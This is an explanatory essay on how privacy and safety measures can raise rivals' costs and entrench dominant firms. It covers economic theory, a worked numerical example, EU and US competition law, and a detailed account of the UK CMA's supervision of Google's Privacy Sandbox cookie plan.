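# When safety or privacy measures entrench dominant AI firms, and how regulators have handled it

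## How a protective measure can weaken competitors

Competition law (antitrust law in the US) limits what a powerful firm may do to its competitors. People also expect powerful firms to keep their products safe and their users' data private, and this can conflict with competition law. A company that controls a web browser, a phone or an AI model can restrict what others do with it and give privacy, security or safety as its reason. A protective measure is any restriction that a firm or a government adopts for such a stated purpose. Often the measure provides the promised protection but also takes away something that smaller firms need to stay in business, so a regulator who strikes it down removes the protection along with the harm to competitors.

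### Raising rivals' costs

In the textbook account of predation, a large firm sells below cost until its small competitors close, then raises its prices. It usually loses more money than its victims do, and any reward comes later. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, described a cheaper way to gain the same advantage, which is to make competing more expensive for rivals than for oneself. The competitors don't have to go bankrupt. As soon as their costs rise, they sell less, and the large firm can raise its price or take some of their customers. Salop and Scheffman (1987), in *Cost-Raising Strategies*, added that the firm need not even have market power in the classical sense.

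*Raising rivals fixed costs*, by Hviid and Olczak, traces the idea to a 1968 article by the economist Oliver Williamson about wages in American mining. An industry-wide wage contract presumably benefited the miners, but it also raised costs for every firm. Small firms did more of their work by hand, so the contract hurt them more than the large mechanised ones.

Salop and Scheffman listed other ways to raise rivals' costs, including advertising races, exclusive deals with distributors and lobbying for regulation that costs competitors more to follow. The most relevant here is the mandatory product standard, which they thought could shut rivals out at almost no cost to the firm behind it. A privacy or security rule that a platform imposes on everyone who builds on it is, in effect, a product standard.

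Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small ones. The small firms take the market price as given and produce until one more unit would cost more than that price. The dominant firm sets the price, knowing that it can sell only what the fringe leaves over. It then adopts a measure that raises costs for every firm, including itself. The strategy pays if the price at which the dominant firm can sell its old output rises by more than its average cost of producing that output. Its margin then widens, and it can adjust its output afterwards if that would raise its profit further. How far the price moves depends a good deal on the buyers. It rises a lot if they have no alternative, but if they would leave at the slightest increase, it cannot rise and the measure only costs the firm money.

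### A worked example

Suppose buyers want 100 − P units at a price of P. The small rivals together supply P − c units, where c is the cost of their cheapest unit, which leaves the dominant firm 100 + c − 2P units to sell. If the dominant firm can make any quantity at a cost of m per unit, its most profitable price is (100 + c + 2m)/4. Before any measure takes effect, c and m are both 20, so the price is 40. The dominant firm sells 40 units at a profit of 20 each, for a total of 800, and the rivals sell 20 units.

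Now the firm introduces a privacy rule that raises its own cost by 2 a unit, so m goes to 22, and its rivals' cost by 8, so c goes to 28. Perhaps the rule bans a technique the rivals rely on, and the firm has a substitute. If the firm still sold 40 units, it could charge 44 each, which is 4 more than before, while its unit cost rises by only 2. It does slightly better by selling 42 units at 43, for a profit of 882.

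A neutral rule could give the same protection but cost every firm 2 a unit. If the firm still sold 40 units, it could charge only 41, which is 1 more than before, while its cost per unit would rise by 2. After adjusting its output, it sells 39 units at 41.5 and earns 760.5. With these particular curves, the price the firm can charge for a given output rises by half of any increase in its rivals' costs, so the firm gains only if the rule costs its rivals more than twice what it costs the firm.

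| | No rule | Lopsided rule | Neutral rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals' cost (c) | 20 | 28 | 22 |
| Dominant firm's cost (m) | 20 | 22 | 22 |
| Market price | 40 | 43 | 41.5 |
| Dominant firm's sales | 40 | 42 | 39 |
| Rivals' sales | 20 | 15 | 19.5 |
| Dominant firm's profit | 800 | 882 | 760.5 |
| Loss to buyers | | 175.5 | 88.875 |
| Loss to rivals | | 87.5 | 9.875 |
| Total loss, net of the firm's gain or loss | | 181 | 138.25 |

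Buyers lose consumer surplus, the gap between what they would have paid and what they do pay, and they lose about twice as much of it under the lopsided rule as under the neutral one. The combined loss to buyers, rivals and the firm, with the firm's extra 82 counted as an offset, is 181 under the lopsided rule and 138.25 under the neutral one.

Those totals leave out the value of the protection itself. Suppose it is worth 200 to the people whose data the rule protects. The lopsided rule then leaves people overall 19 better off than no rule, so a regulator who banned it without replacing it would do harm. The neutral rule would leave them 61.75 better off. A measure can therefore be worth having even if its design favours its author. If the protection were worth only 160, the lopsided rule would do net harm, while the neutral rule would still do some good.

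The result is 882 whether the firm wrote the rule to protect users or to hurt competitors, so the effect does not depend on intent. Even a sincere firm has little reason to look for a neutral rule, because it earns 121.5 more under the lopsided one.

The example holds demand fixed, which suits a rule that protects people other than the buyers. If buyers value the protection themselves, they will pay more for the product, and Salop and Scheffman allowed that they can then be better off even at a higher price. A real regulator also would not be given the values of c and m, but market shares offer a clue. In the example, the dominant firm's share of sales stays at two-thirds under the neutral rule and rises to about 74 percent under the lopsided one.

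### Harm to competitors and harm to competition

Plenty of good conduct hurts competitors. A firm with a better product, for example, forces its competitors to spend money catching up. *Anticompetitive Exclusion* (Krattenmaker and Salop, 1986) therefore turns the economics into a two-part test for courts. They ask first whether the conduct unavoidably and significantly raises competitors' costs and, if it does, whether the firm can now price above the competitive level. A plaintiff who proves only the higher costs has shown harm to competitors but not to competition.

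They were also careful about foreclosure, which means shutting competitors out of customers or an input they need. A buyer that takes a supplier off the open market takes its own demand off too, so the remaining buyers may well pay the same price as before. American courts, however, had tended to infer harm simply because a supplier had tied itself to one buyer. Foreclosure harms competitors when they have no good substitute. In one case they discussed, a group of railroads owned the only railway bridges across the Mississippi at St. Louis and could make other railroads cross on worse terms. In another, the aluminium producer Alcoa got some electric utilities to promise not to sell power to other aluminium makers. Alcoa apparently bought no electricity from those utilities itself, so it is hard to see what purpose the promises served except to raise competitors' costs. Similarly, according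 to Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026), a firm that cuts off a customer it competes with can cripple that rival only when the rival has no alternative.

Some scholars proposed checking whether the firm's own sales rose, and treating an increase as a sign that customers were getting a better deal. Krattenmaker and Salop replied that under this test, a firm that demolished all its rivals' plants would escape liability. The lopsided privacy rule would pass too, because the firm's sales rise from 40 to 42, even though the market's total falls from 60 to 57.

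Liebeler criticized the theory in *Exclusion and Efficiency*, pointing out that the Supreme Court had spent the previous decade moving away from cases that a plaintiff could win by proving private injury alone, and that Krattenmaker and Salop now wanted a new approach to complaints from competitors. The concern is fair, because the party best placed to complain about raised costs is a competitor, who has a strong incentive to exaggerate. The requirement to show power over price answers much of this concern, and Krattenmaker and Salop themselves expected few claims to survive their test.

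### The questions European authorities ask

Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids firms from abusing a dominant position. The European Commission, which enforces it, adopted its first guidelines on exclusionary abuse on 3 September 2026 and withdrew the guidance it had used since 2009, according to its *Application of Article 102 TFEU*. In Britain, Chapter II of the Competition Act 1998 is based on Article 102 and forbids abuse of dominance in nearly the same words. The Competition and Markets Authority enforces it, but the Commission's guidelines have not bound Britain since it left the EU.

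Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102 of the Treaty* (2026), an authority first asks whether the firm is dominant, meaning strong enough to act to an appreciable extent independently of its competitors and customers. A share of 50 percent or more, held over time, is normally enough evidence on its own. Below 40 percent, the Commission thinks dominance is unlikely, though possible where customers depend on the firm. High shares count for less in fast-growing markets with short innovation cycles, because they may not last. Dominance is legal, but a dominant firm has a special responsibility and may have to give up practices that its smaller competitors use freely.

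The authority must next show that the firm has departed from "competition on the merits" (roughly, winning customers with a better or cheaper product) and that its conduct is capable of excluding competitors. The second requirement is fairly easy to meet. The authority need not prove direct harm to consumers, and the effects that count include higher barriers to entry and competitors being less able to put pressure on the dominant firm. The authority need not prove intent either, though evidence of a plan to restrict competition helps its case, and good intentions do not clear the firm.

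How strict the test is depends on what the firm did. Self-preferencing means that a platform treats its own services better than those of competitors who depend on it. This is not generally unlawful, but it can be when a firm uses its dominance in one market to favour its product in another by means other than merit, especially if it controls competitors' terms of access. A refusal to supply is harder to challenge. If the firm developed the input solely for its own use, it has to share only when the input is indispensable to the firm requesting it and the refusal could eliminate all effective competition from that firm. If it developed the input for outsiders to use and then restricts them, the ordinary test applies, and the input need not be indispensable. A dominant firm that writes the rules of a market and also sells in it runs the greatest risk. If the rules let it deny competitors access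 at its own discretion, without transparent and objective criteria, the European Commission may treat them as harmful by nature, in which case a defence will rarely succeed.

A measure that excludes competitors can still be lawful if the firm shows an objective justification, meaning that the measure is necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. The firm bears the burden of proof, and vague or theoretical claims are not enough. Protecting the integrity or security of its own service can qualify, as can a public interest such as product safety. The Commission regards a public interest as genuine if it comes from legislation, soft law or an impartial standards process, so a firm that wrote its own safety standard would seem to start from a weaker position than one that follows someone else's.

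Courts have dealt with pretextual justifications before. Hilti, a maker of nail guns, required customers who bought its patented cartridges to buy its nails too. In 1991 an EU court held that a dominant firm may not eliminate products on its own initiative because it considers them dangerous, even if it is right about the danger. In a case against the drug company AstraZeneca, a court disbelieved the company's justification partly because no internal document supported it and partly because the company had acted differently in different member states.

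The last test is whether there is a less restrictive alternative, meaning another way to get the same protection with less harm to competition. If there is, the measure is disproportionate and the defence fails. In the worked example, the neutral rule is a less restrictive alternative to the lopsided one, so the defence of the lopsided rule fails even when the protection is worth 200 and the rule does more good than harm. The firm can also plead efficiency, meaning benefits that consumers share and that outweigh the harm. The European Commission counts security and privacy as part of a product's quality, so better privacy could qualify, but the firm must again show that it could not have achieved the benefit without the restriction.

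Article 102 does not apply when legislation dictates a firm's conduct and leaves no room for competition, because the firm made no choice of its own. If the firm had a choice, complying with another law is not a defence.

### Where American law differs

Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the American counterpart of Article 102, forbids monopolisation. According to Law360's *Duke Energy Settlement Raises Key Antitrust Questions* (2026), it does not prohibit a monopoly that a firm acquired or kept by lawful means, such as a better product or better business sense.

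American courts judge much disputed conduct under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show harm to competition. If the defendant then offers a legitimate benefit, the plaintiff has to show that the defendant could have achieved it by substantially less restrictive means. Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, challenged Apple under this rule over its requirement that iPhone apps use Apple's App Store and payment system. The Congressional Research Service's *Appeals Court Holds That Apple’s “Walled Garden” Does Not Violate Federal Antitrust Law* reports that Apple defended its rules both as protecting privacy and security and as letting it earn money from its intellectual property. According to the law firm Weintraub Tobin's summary, *Apple Prevails on “Epic” Antitrust Claim*, the trial court accepted that Apple had meant to improve security and privacy. The appeals court saw value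 in letting users choose a closed system at a marginally higher price.

In *Epic Games, Inc. v. Apple, Inc* (2023), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled against Epic because it had proved neither its market definition nor a substantially less restrictive alternative. The American Antitrust Institute's *A Mixed Bag for Antitrust Enforcement in the Tech Space* explains that, under the ruling, a court must still balance benefits against harms when a plaintiff fails to prove such an alternative. The burden of proof is very different in Europe, where Article 102 requires a dominant firm to show that its restriction was necessary, whereas Epic had to show that Apple could have used a milder one. Outsiders seldom know a security system well enough to design its replacement, so who bears that burden can decide a case.

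American law is weaker still on refusals to deal. In January 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled against AliveCor, which complained that Apple had stopped sharing data from an old heart-rate algorithm with outside app developers. The court called this a refusal to deal and applied "the general rule that there is no antitrust duty to deal". The exceptions are narrow, and a commentary in the Network Law Review identifies two in the court's reasoning. One covers essential facilities, which are inputs that a competitor cannot do without. The other comes from *Aspen Skiing* (1985), in which a company that ran three of Aspen's four main ski areas stopped offering a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. It applies only if the firm ended a profitable arrangement, and other courts recognise no exception beyond it.

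American antitrust law can still require a firm to deal with its competitors, though the duty is weak. *Antitrust for the AI Era* (Kanter, 2026) quotes an appeals court that in 2020 rejected the cable company Comcast's argument that the Supreme Court had abolished refusal-to-deal claims. On 5 October 2026 the Ninth Circuit revived two class actions over dental aligners, reversing a judgment for the defendant and clarifying how the burden of proof shifts in refusal-to-deal cases, according to the law firm A&O Shearman (2026). A smaller firm that loses access to a platform nevertheless has a much better chance of a remedy in Europe. Brookings sees little hope for such firms in current American antitrust law and thinks helping them would take a new statute.

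### Two ways to get it wrong

An authority can mistakenly block a measure that offers real protection or approve one that is a pretext. Krattenmaker and Salop rejected policies that avoid one of these errors by always committing the other. They argued that if judges' difficulty in identifying efficient exclusionary conduct justified allowing all of it, the same reasoning would justify giving up merger control and price-fixing cases. Forbidding all exclusionary conduct would lose the real savings that some of it produces.

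The European rules are more likely to block measures that do protect users, since a firm with a sound reason may fail to prove it, while the American rules are more likely to approve pretexts. Abbott (2026), in *Competing Too Well*, complains that the new EU guidelines give the Commission wide discretion to decide when vigorous competition has become unlawful exclusion. He has a point about the exclusion test, because almost any costly rule raises barriers to entry a little. Even the neutral rule in the example reduces the rivals' sales by half a unit. The authority therefore has to do most of the sorting between protective measures and pretexts when it assesses the firm's justification, although it knows less about the technology than the firm does.

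Simply approving or banning a measure also works badly when the protection is real but the design favours the dominant firm. In the example, with protection worth 200, a ban gives up 19, and approval gives up the further 42.75 that the neutral rule would have saved. Reaching the neutral rule requires changing the design, which is easier before the measure takes effect than after competitors have lost their customers. That is why the UK regulator chose to supervise Google's Privacy Sandbox, a plan to remove the small files that let advertisers recognise a person across websites, while Google was still building it.

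## Google's plan to remove third-party cookies, and what the UK regulator required

A cookie is a short string of letters and numbers that a website gives to a browser. The browser stores it and sends it back whenever it contacts that site again, so the site can recognise a returning visitor. A first-party cookie comes from the site the person is visiting, while a third-party cookie comes from a different site that supplies part of the page, often an ad or a social media button.

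Suppose someone reads an online newspaper that carries an ad from an ad company. The browser contacts the company's server, which sends back the ad and a cookie containing an identifier, say 7391. The next day, the same person looks at hiking boots in an online shop that uses the same ad company. The browser sends the cookie back to the company's server, so the company learns that browser 7391 has read the newspaper and looked at boots. A company with code on thousands of sites can assemble a long browsing history.

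Advertisers use such histories to pick ads that match a person's interests. The shop can also pay to show its boots again to people who left without buying (retargeting). Cookies help advertisers limit how often one person sees an ad and check whether people who saw it later bought something (attribution). According to the CMA's *Decision to accept commitments offered by Google* (2022), third-party cookies were the main way for publishers and ad tech firms (the companies that buy, sell and place online ads automatically) to recognise the same person on different sites.

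Google runs much of this trade. The CMA estimated that Google's buying tools handled 50 to 60 percent of the British spending that went through such tools, and that its selling tools had a similar share on the publishers' side. Google also competes with the newspapers that use its tools by selling ads on its own sites, including Search and YouTube. Its Chrome browser accounted for about 49 percent of British page views in 2021.

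### Moving ad targeting into the browser

Google announced the Privacy Sandbox in August 2019. In January 2020 it said it planned to remove third-party cookies from Chrome within two years, once replacement tools met the needs of users, publishers and advertisers and Google had ways to stop workarounds. In June 2021 it postponed the removal to late 2023.

Under the plan, Chrome would take over the work that ad companies did with cookies. It would record a user's browsing on their own device and pass on only limited information. Google was still changing the designs when the CMA accepted its promises in February 2022, so the descriptions below cover the three main tools as they stood then.

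Topics was the tool for matching ads to interests. A classifier assigns websites to subjects on a public list of 350. Each week Chrome works out a person's top five subjects from the sites they visited that use the tool. When an ad company on a page asks for them, Chrome returns one of the five for each of the last three weeks, so the company receives at most three subjects and no browsing history. Google estimated that a subject carries about 8 bits of information, compared with 16 for the label in an earlier version called FLoC, which Google dropped in January 2022. Eight bits can separate people into 256 groups and 16 bits into about 65,000, so the newer label is much less useful for identifying one person, but it also gives advertisers less information.

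Protected Audience, then called FLEDGE, was for retargeting. When someone looks at boots, the shop can have the browser add that person to an interest group, which the browser stores along with the shop's code for bidding on ads. When the person later opens a newspaper page with space for an ad, the browser runs an auction on the device, using each group's code to make a bid and the newspaper's rules to pick a winner. It then shows the winning ad in a sealed frame, so the newspaper's page cannot read the ad and learn that this reader wants boots.

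Attribution Reporting was a tool for checking whether ads worked. An advertiser attached a note to its ad naming the site where it hoped to make a sale, and the browser saved the note when someone saw or clicked the ad. If that person later bought something on the site, the browser reported the sale to the publisher and the advertiser after a delay, without any information about the buyer. The browser also replaced a share of the reports with random ones, so that no single report was reliable evidence about one person. Google was exploring a second version that would combine data from many browsers and give more detailed totals.

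The random reports distort the results of small campaigns more than large ones, so a rule that applies equally to all advertisers can still favour those with more data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the browser sends the result of a coin flip instead of the truth one time in ten. An ad that drew 1,000 clicks and 50 sales would then produce about 95 reports of a sale, 45 of them true and 50 random. An advertiser who knows the rate can subtract the 50 and divide by 0.9 to estimate the true number, but chance will typically move the estimate by about 8 sales, or 15 percent. With 100,000 clicks and 5,000 sales, the typical error is about 77 sales, or 1.5 percent.

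Google also planned to close off other ways of recognising people, including fingerprinting, which identifies a device by combining details such as its browser version and settings. Chrome would send websites fewer of these details and hide the person's IP address, the number that identifies their internet connection. A tool called First-Party Sets would let a company declare that several of its domains belong together, so that cookies would keep working across them. Google indicated that common ownership might decide which domains qualified, and few companies own as many popular domains as Google.

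### The case for removing the cookies

Google had a good argument for removing third-party cookies from Chrome. The CMA acknowledged that cookies had let companies collect data on a scale that raised doubts about privacy and compliance with data protection law. Apple's Safari and Mozilla's Firefox already blocked third-party cookies by default, so Google was proposing to give Chrome users a protection they could already get by switching browsers.

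Google also tried to develop replacements for third-party cookies. Its stated aim was to make the web more private without cutting publishers off from the advertising that pays for their work. Three publishers told the CMA that they earned substantially less per page on Safari and Firefox than on browsers that still allowed the cookies. Google revised its designs after criticism, replacing FLoC with Topics and changing the retargeting tool so that bidders could run their own code on servers they chose.

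The privacy argument for removing third-party cookies is weaker for tracking inside a single company, because Google could still recognise a signed-in person on Search and again on YouTube. Several firms that responded to the CMA's consultations objected that this kind of tracking can be just as intrusive, and some suspected that Google's real aim was to hurt competitors. The CMA replied that Google's promises did not imply that data a company collects on its own sites is more secure than data from other people's sites. Neither the CMA nor the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces British data protection law, had reached a conclusion on how the plan would affect privacy.

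### Three concerns

In July 2020 the CMA published a study of digital advertising that raised concerns about the plan. That autumn the CMA received complaints, including one from an industry group then called Marketers for an Open Web, and on 7 January 2021 it opened an investigation under Chapter II of the Competition Act.

The CMA first had to consider whether Google was dominant in web browsers. Chrome had 49 percent of page views, just below the level that is normally enough to show dominance in European law, but the CMA thought this figure understated Google's position. Chrome and other browsers built on Chromium, the open-source software that Google created, together had about 63 percent. These included Microsoft's Edge. Publishers cannot choose which browser their readers use, and Safari and Firefox were poor substitutes for publishers selling targeted ads because they already blocked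 third-party cookies. Excluding those two browsers, Chrome had more than three-quarters of page views. The privacy protections of Google's competitors therefore made publishers more dependent on Chrome. The CMA's preliminary view was that Google was likely to be dominant, and it never had to make a final finding.

The CMA then set out three ways the plan could do harm without supervision. The first was that rivals would lose tracking that Google kept. The CMA doubted that the new tools would work as well as cookies. Advertisers would get broad topics of interest instead of individual browsing histories, and delayed or noisy reports instead of immediate ones. Ad companies also competed on how they defined audiences, and that competition might end if Chrome defined audiences for everyone.

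Without third-party cookies, Google could still use data from its own services. The CMA listed Search and other Google services, Android, the browsing history that some people sync to their Google account, the customer lists that advertisers upload, and Google Analytics, which many websites use to count their visitors. Google replied that other publishers could use first-party cookies too, that it made "extremely limited" use of its own data to place ads on other companies' sites, and that its measurement of ads there also relied on third-party cookies. But those limits were company policy, which Google had relaxed before. In 2019 it told the CMA that it was applying signed-in data for display advertising to 75 percent of traffic.

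The best evidence that removing third-party cookies would matter came from an experiment by Google. The CMA analysed the British data and found that publishers' revenue per page view fell by 70 percent in the short term without the cookies. This probably overstates the loss if all publishers lost them at once, because publishers without cookies in the experiment were competing with others who still had them. The figure is a better guide to the situation that worried the CMA, in which one very large seller of ads could still target its ads and the others could not. Some advertisers might also have moved their money from display ads to search ads, where Google had more than 90 percent of the British market.

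**Google could favour its own ad business through Chrome.** The plan would move several jobs done by independent ad companies into a browser owned by one of their competitors. Google could give its own services a faster connection to the new tools, or pass them the IP addresses that Chrome would hide from everyone else. An early design for retargeting would have revealed part of rival bidders' methods to Chrome, though Google had dropped that feature. Advertisers who buy ads through Google would also depend on Chrome to report whether the ads had worked, which the CMA described as Google "marking its own homework". Google already ran the most popular measurement tool, but advertisers could choose an independent one, whereas they have no control over which browser their customers use.

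**Users would not get a real choice.** Safari and Firefox blocked third-party cookies by default but let people turn them back on. Google had not decided whether Chrome would allow this, and users might have had little control over how the new tools used their browsing history. The CMA thought that some users would accept tracking in return for more relevant ads, and that a browser facing real competition would let users choose. Unlike the other two concerns, this one is about exploiting customers rather than excluding competitors. It also shows that the CMA did not assume more blocking was always better for users.

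### Harm from an announcement

The CMA also thought that Google's announcements were likely to be an abuse in themselves, even before Google removed any cookies. It drew on a 2019 tribunal judgment involving Royal Mail, the British postal company. Senior Google staff had given a two-year deadline without settling what would replace the cookies. Studies that Google cited in its August 2019 announcement had found that publishers lose an average of 52 percent of their advertising revenue when missing cookies make ads less relevant, so the CMA thought Google probably knew the effect its plans would have. Advertisers and publishers had already begun to change their businesses in anticipation.

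Competitors need advance notice of a dominant firm's plans more than anyone, so this part of the case is the least convincing if it means that such a firm should keep quiet about them. The harm came from the combination of a firm deadline and too little information, and the CMA identified two causes, one of which was unequal information. Only Google knew how it would judge the tools and how well they worked. In January 2021, for example, it said that advertisers using FLoC could expect at least 95 percent of the conversions per dollar that cookies gave them. Some firms complained that Google had not published enough evidence to check such claims, and a year later it abandoned FLoC.

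The other cause was that firms did not trust Google, which stood to gain from a bad design and made its decisions without independent oversight. The CMA therefore wanted Google to disclose more and someone else to check the disclosures, since firms would still have doubted information that no one else had checked.

### What Google promised

Google offered commitments, which are binding promises that let a competition authority close its case without deciding whether the firm broke the law. Google sent a draft in March 2021, and the CMA consulted publicly on a formal offer in June. The CMA received 45 written responses from ad companies, publishers and others. Most welcomed the offer but asked for changes.

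Google had promised not to remove third-party cookies without notice. The first draft of its commitments counted it as removal if Chrome cleared them more often than every 30 days. Google could still have cleared them every 31 days without notice, so the final text raised the threshold to 90 days. After a second consultation, which drew 29 responses, the CMA accepted the commitments on 11 February 2022, about 13 months after opening the case.

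The full text is in the CMA's *Google Commitments Offer* (2022). It begins with the purpose, which was to address the three concerns, and five factors that Google had to take into account in designing the tools:

- privacy and compliance with data protection law
- competition in digital advertising
- the effect on publishers and advertisers, including publishers' revenue
- users' experience and control over their data
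- technical feasibility and cost

The criteria have no weights or minimum scores, so Google and the CMA could agree on them and still disagree about whether a particular tool was good enough.

Google agreed to publish these factors and its timetable for each tool, and to mention the CMA's oversight in its main updates. It had to run a public feedback process, consider reasonable suggestions from publishers, advertisers and ad tech firms, and report each quarter on how it had responded. Google's *The path forward with the Privacy Sandbox* promised a website with a feedback form by the end of February 2022. Google also had to instruct and train its staff not to make claims to other firms that contradicted the commitments.

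Google had to meet the CMA at least once a month until it removed the cookies, and tell it about important changes. At least once a quarter, it also had to share its plans for user controls and the research behind them. Google had to try to agree with the CMA on the design of significant tests, test the tools both separately and together, and publish the important results in enough detail for other firms to judge what they meant for their own businesses. The CMA could reopen its case if it raised a concern in writing and the two sides could not resolve it within 20 working days, or if Google refused for 20 working days to run a test the way the CMA wanted. The CMA would involve the ICO throughout.

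The limits on Google's use of data would apply only once Chrome stopped supporting third-party cookies. They covered the use of personal data to track people for targeting or measuring ads, with an exception for preventing spam and fraud.

| Source of personal data | Ads on Google's own sites | Ads on other companies' sites |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome browsing history | Barred | Barred |
| Customers' Google Analytics accounts | Barred | Barred |
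| Google's own services, such as Search and YouTube | Allowed | Barred |
| Customer lists that advertisers upload to Google | Allowed | Barred |

The "allowed" entries are the weakest point in the agreement. Google could have kept using a person's searches to choose their ads on YouTube, while a newspaper competing for the same advertiser would have lost the use of third-party cookies. This was a large part of the CMA's original concern. The CMA said it could influence the design of the tools and, if the problem remained, reopen the case and consider making Google keep some sources of data separate. Publishers therefore had to rely on the CMA being willing to act later.

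**Non-discrimination.** Google promised not to design or run the tools in ways that distort competition by favouring its own ad business. Any feature it removed from Chrome would disappear for its own ad services too. If a rival gave Chrome sensitive information, Google could use it only for the purpose for which the rival gave it. Until it removed the cookies, Google also could not change its policies for four of its ad products to restrict customers' use of other companies' alternatives, except in exceptional circumstances or where the law required it.

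Google had to give the CMA at least 60 days' notice, known as the standstill period, before removing third-party cookies, and the CMA could extend this to 120 days. In the meantime, Google could not enforce a planned cap on the information each website could request from Chrome. It could hide IP addresses only if it made reasonable efforts to let sites keep detecting fraud and tailoring pages to a visitor's country or region.

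The CMA had no formal veto under the standstill, but if it and Google still disagreed at the end, it could reopen its investigation and impose interim measures, which are temporary orders that apply during an investigation. Normally the CMA can reopen a closed case only if circumstances have changed materially, or if it suspects that the firm breached its commitments or gave it incomplete or misleading information. Google accepted in advance that unresolved concerns at the end of the standstill would count as a material change, so it would have been hard for Google to argue later that the CMA had no grounds to act. But under the Competition Act, commitments lapse when the authority imposes interim measures, so the CMA would have given up Google's promises by doing so.

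**Reporting and independent checks.** Google had to send the CMA a progress report within three working days of the end of each quarter, along with a statement of compliance signed by its chief executive or a delegate. It had to report any breach within five working days of learning of it. Google also had to appoint and pay for a monitoring trustee, an outside body approved by the CMA, to check whether Google was keeping its promises.

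The CMA approved ING Bank as trustee on 23 March 2022, according to its *Investigation into Google’s ‘Privacy Sandbox’ browser changes*. On 26 September it approved the appointment of S-RM, a risk consultancy, as technical expert to help the bank follow the data flows. The trustee's job included reviewing the logs that showed who inside Google had used the restricted data. It was responsible for monitoring Google's promises on data and non-discrimination, and any attempts to get round them. The CMA had to judge whether Google was consulting properly and whether the tools worked.

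Google's commitments were to last six years, until February 2028, unless the CMA released it earlier. The CMA (2022) expected that its Digital Markets Unit might later take over this kind of work. English law governed the commitments, and the courts of England and Wales had exclusive jurisdiction. The CMA's concerns were about competition in Britain, but the text has no territorial limit. It binds Google's parent company, Alphabet, and the whole corporate group, and it defines removal as Chrome ending support for third-party cookies, without mentioning British users. Read literally, it required Google to notify the CMA before removing the cookies anywhere. The commitments did not cover a similar plan for Google's Android phone software, which Google announced on 16 February 2022, five days after the decision.

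### Why the CMA did not ban the plan or fine Google

The main reason not to ban the plan was that Google had not finished designing the new tools. The harm depended on choices Google had yet to make, and if the tools worked as well as cookies, most of the first concern would disappear. A ban would also have kept in place the tracking that the plan was supposed to end.

The CMA also thought that a decision on whether Google had broken the law might take a few more years. By then Google could have removed the cookies, and some of its competitors might have gone out of business. A fine would have punished Google for what it had already done without changing the design.

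Some respondents wanted the CMA to go further. One ad company asked it to make Google return Chrome to how it worked in July 2020, and an industry group proposed an order that would stay suspended as long as Google kept its promises. A publisher suggested an interim order that the CMA could relax in stages as Google met its targets. The CMA replied that the Competition Act does not allow commitments and interim measures on the same matter at the same time. It also said that its powers in such cases, unlike its powers over mergers, do not expressly include restoring the previous situation.

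The CMA also had to show that closing the case without a finding against Google would not weaken deterrence. Its guidance says that it is very unlikely to accept commitments for serious abuses such as predatory pricing. It treated this case differently partly because Google's stated purpose was to improve privacy. This is a little awkward, because the CMA had been careful not to endorse that purpose, and the wording changed during the negotiations so that Google's aim became its "stated aim". A firm that gives privacy as its reason may therefore get a gentler procedure before anyone has tested the claim. Under the commitments, Google accepted years of supervision without an admission or a finding against it, and the CMA gave up the chance to establish in law that the plan was an abuse.

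The CMA also had limited means of enforcing the commitments. If Google broke one without a reasonable excuse, the CMA could reopen the case or ask a court to order Google to comply. The limits on data never took effect, because Google eventually kept third-party cookies in Chrome and the CMA (2025) released it from the commitments.

### Why two regulators worked together

A competition regulator can measure what publishers would lose without third-party cookies, but it has no special expertise in how much privacy people would gain. A privacy regulator knows privacy better than competition, so it might welcome any reduction in cross-site tracking, even if a few large companies ended up with most of the data. Acting alone, either regulator could have approved a bad design or blocked a good one while doing its job properly.

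The CMA and the ICO began discussing the plan through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which brings British regulators together, before the CMA opened its case. They held joint meetings with Google and other firms, and in May 2021 they published a joint statement on competition and data protection. The commitments made this cooperation more formal by requiring the CMA to consult the ICO before telling Google during the standstill that its concerns remained. They also required Google to consider both privacy and competition, among other factors. Stephen Bonner of the ICO (2022) said that consumers benefit when organisations consider data protection, privacy and competition together.

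In November 2021 the ICO published its general expectations for new kinds of online advertising. It did not assess Google's individual tools, partly because they were at different stages of development. So when the CMA accepted Google's commitments, neither regulator could yet say how much removing the cookies would improve privacy.

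## How the supervision worked and why it ended

The CMA ended Google's commitments on 17 October 2025, more than two years early, after Google had given up the plan they covered. In the three years and eight months the commitments were in force, the CMA and the ICO won some changes to the new tools, but they never reached the stage of deciding whether Google could remove the cookies.

### Reports every quarter

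Google sent its first report on 16 May 2022, and ING Bank, the monitoring trustee, told the CMA it had no concerns. The CMA published its first assessment in July. According to the CMA, the reports came out every quarter until April 2024. AdExchanger's *The CMA wants to wash its hands of the Privacy Sandbox* described the system as one in which "a lot of people were writing a lot of reports". Google's reports listed comments from ad companies and publishers alongside Chrome's replies, so a small firm with no contacts at Google could see how Google had answered others with the same problem. Firms could also complain anonymously through the CMA, which helped those that depended on Google for business.

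In its report on the first quarter of 2024, CMA (2024) graded Google "compliant" under all six headings of the commitments. The grade meant only that Google had followed the agreed process. In the same report, the CMA listed problems Google still had to solve before removing third-party cookies.

One of them was Google Ad Manager, the software that served more than 90 percent of display ads in Britain. In Protected Audience, the browser's new auction system, several selling platforms could each hold a round, and a top-level seller would then choose among the winners. Google proposed that Ad Manager take part only as the top-level seller, which would have let Google make the final choice in those auctions. The CMA also objected that Google would keep wide discretion over the tools after the cookies were gone, and it wanted some independent decision-making. The main gap in the 2022 promises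 concerned the data Google could use to sell ads on its own sites, and the CMA was discussing tighter limits on that.

By then the ICO had begun to assess individual tools, and it had doubts about Topics, which gave advertisers a few of a person's interests. Google did not forbid companies from using those interests for purposes other than advertising, and the consent prompt might not make this clear. A company could also build a longer profile by storing the interests it received each week. Google agreed to rewrite the prompt and to tell developers more clearly that they needed consent for each purpose. It also began looking for ways to detect misuse.

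### Changes to the plan

The CMA's *Google's Privacy Sandbox commitments* (2023) reports that Google revised First-Party Sets, which let a company's own domains share cookies, after feedback that it might put smaller firms at a disadvantage. The CMA also made Google publish the effects of cutting the browser details that websites receive, including any delays for ad companies.

Google also scaled back other parts of the plan. In 2024 it dropped its proposed cap on the information each website could request, and it later limited IP address hiding to Incognito, Chrome's private browsing mode. Chrome did send sites fewer browser details by default, but sites could still get the rest by requesting them. The CMA concluded in 2025 that the actual reduction was "limited or non-existent".

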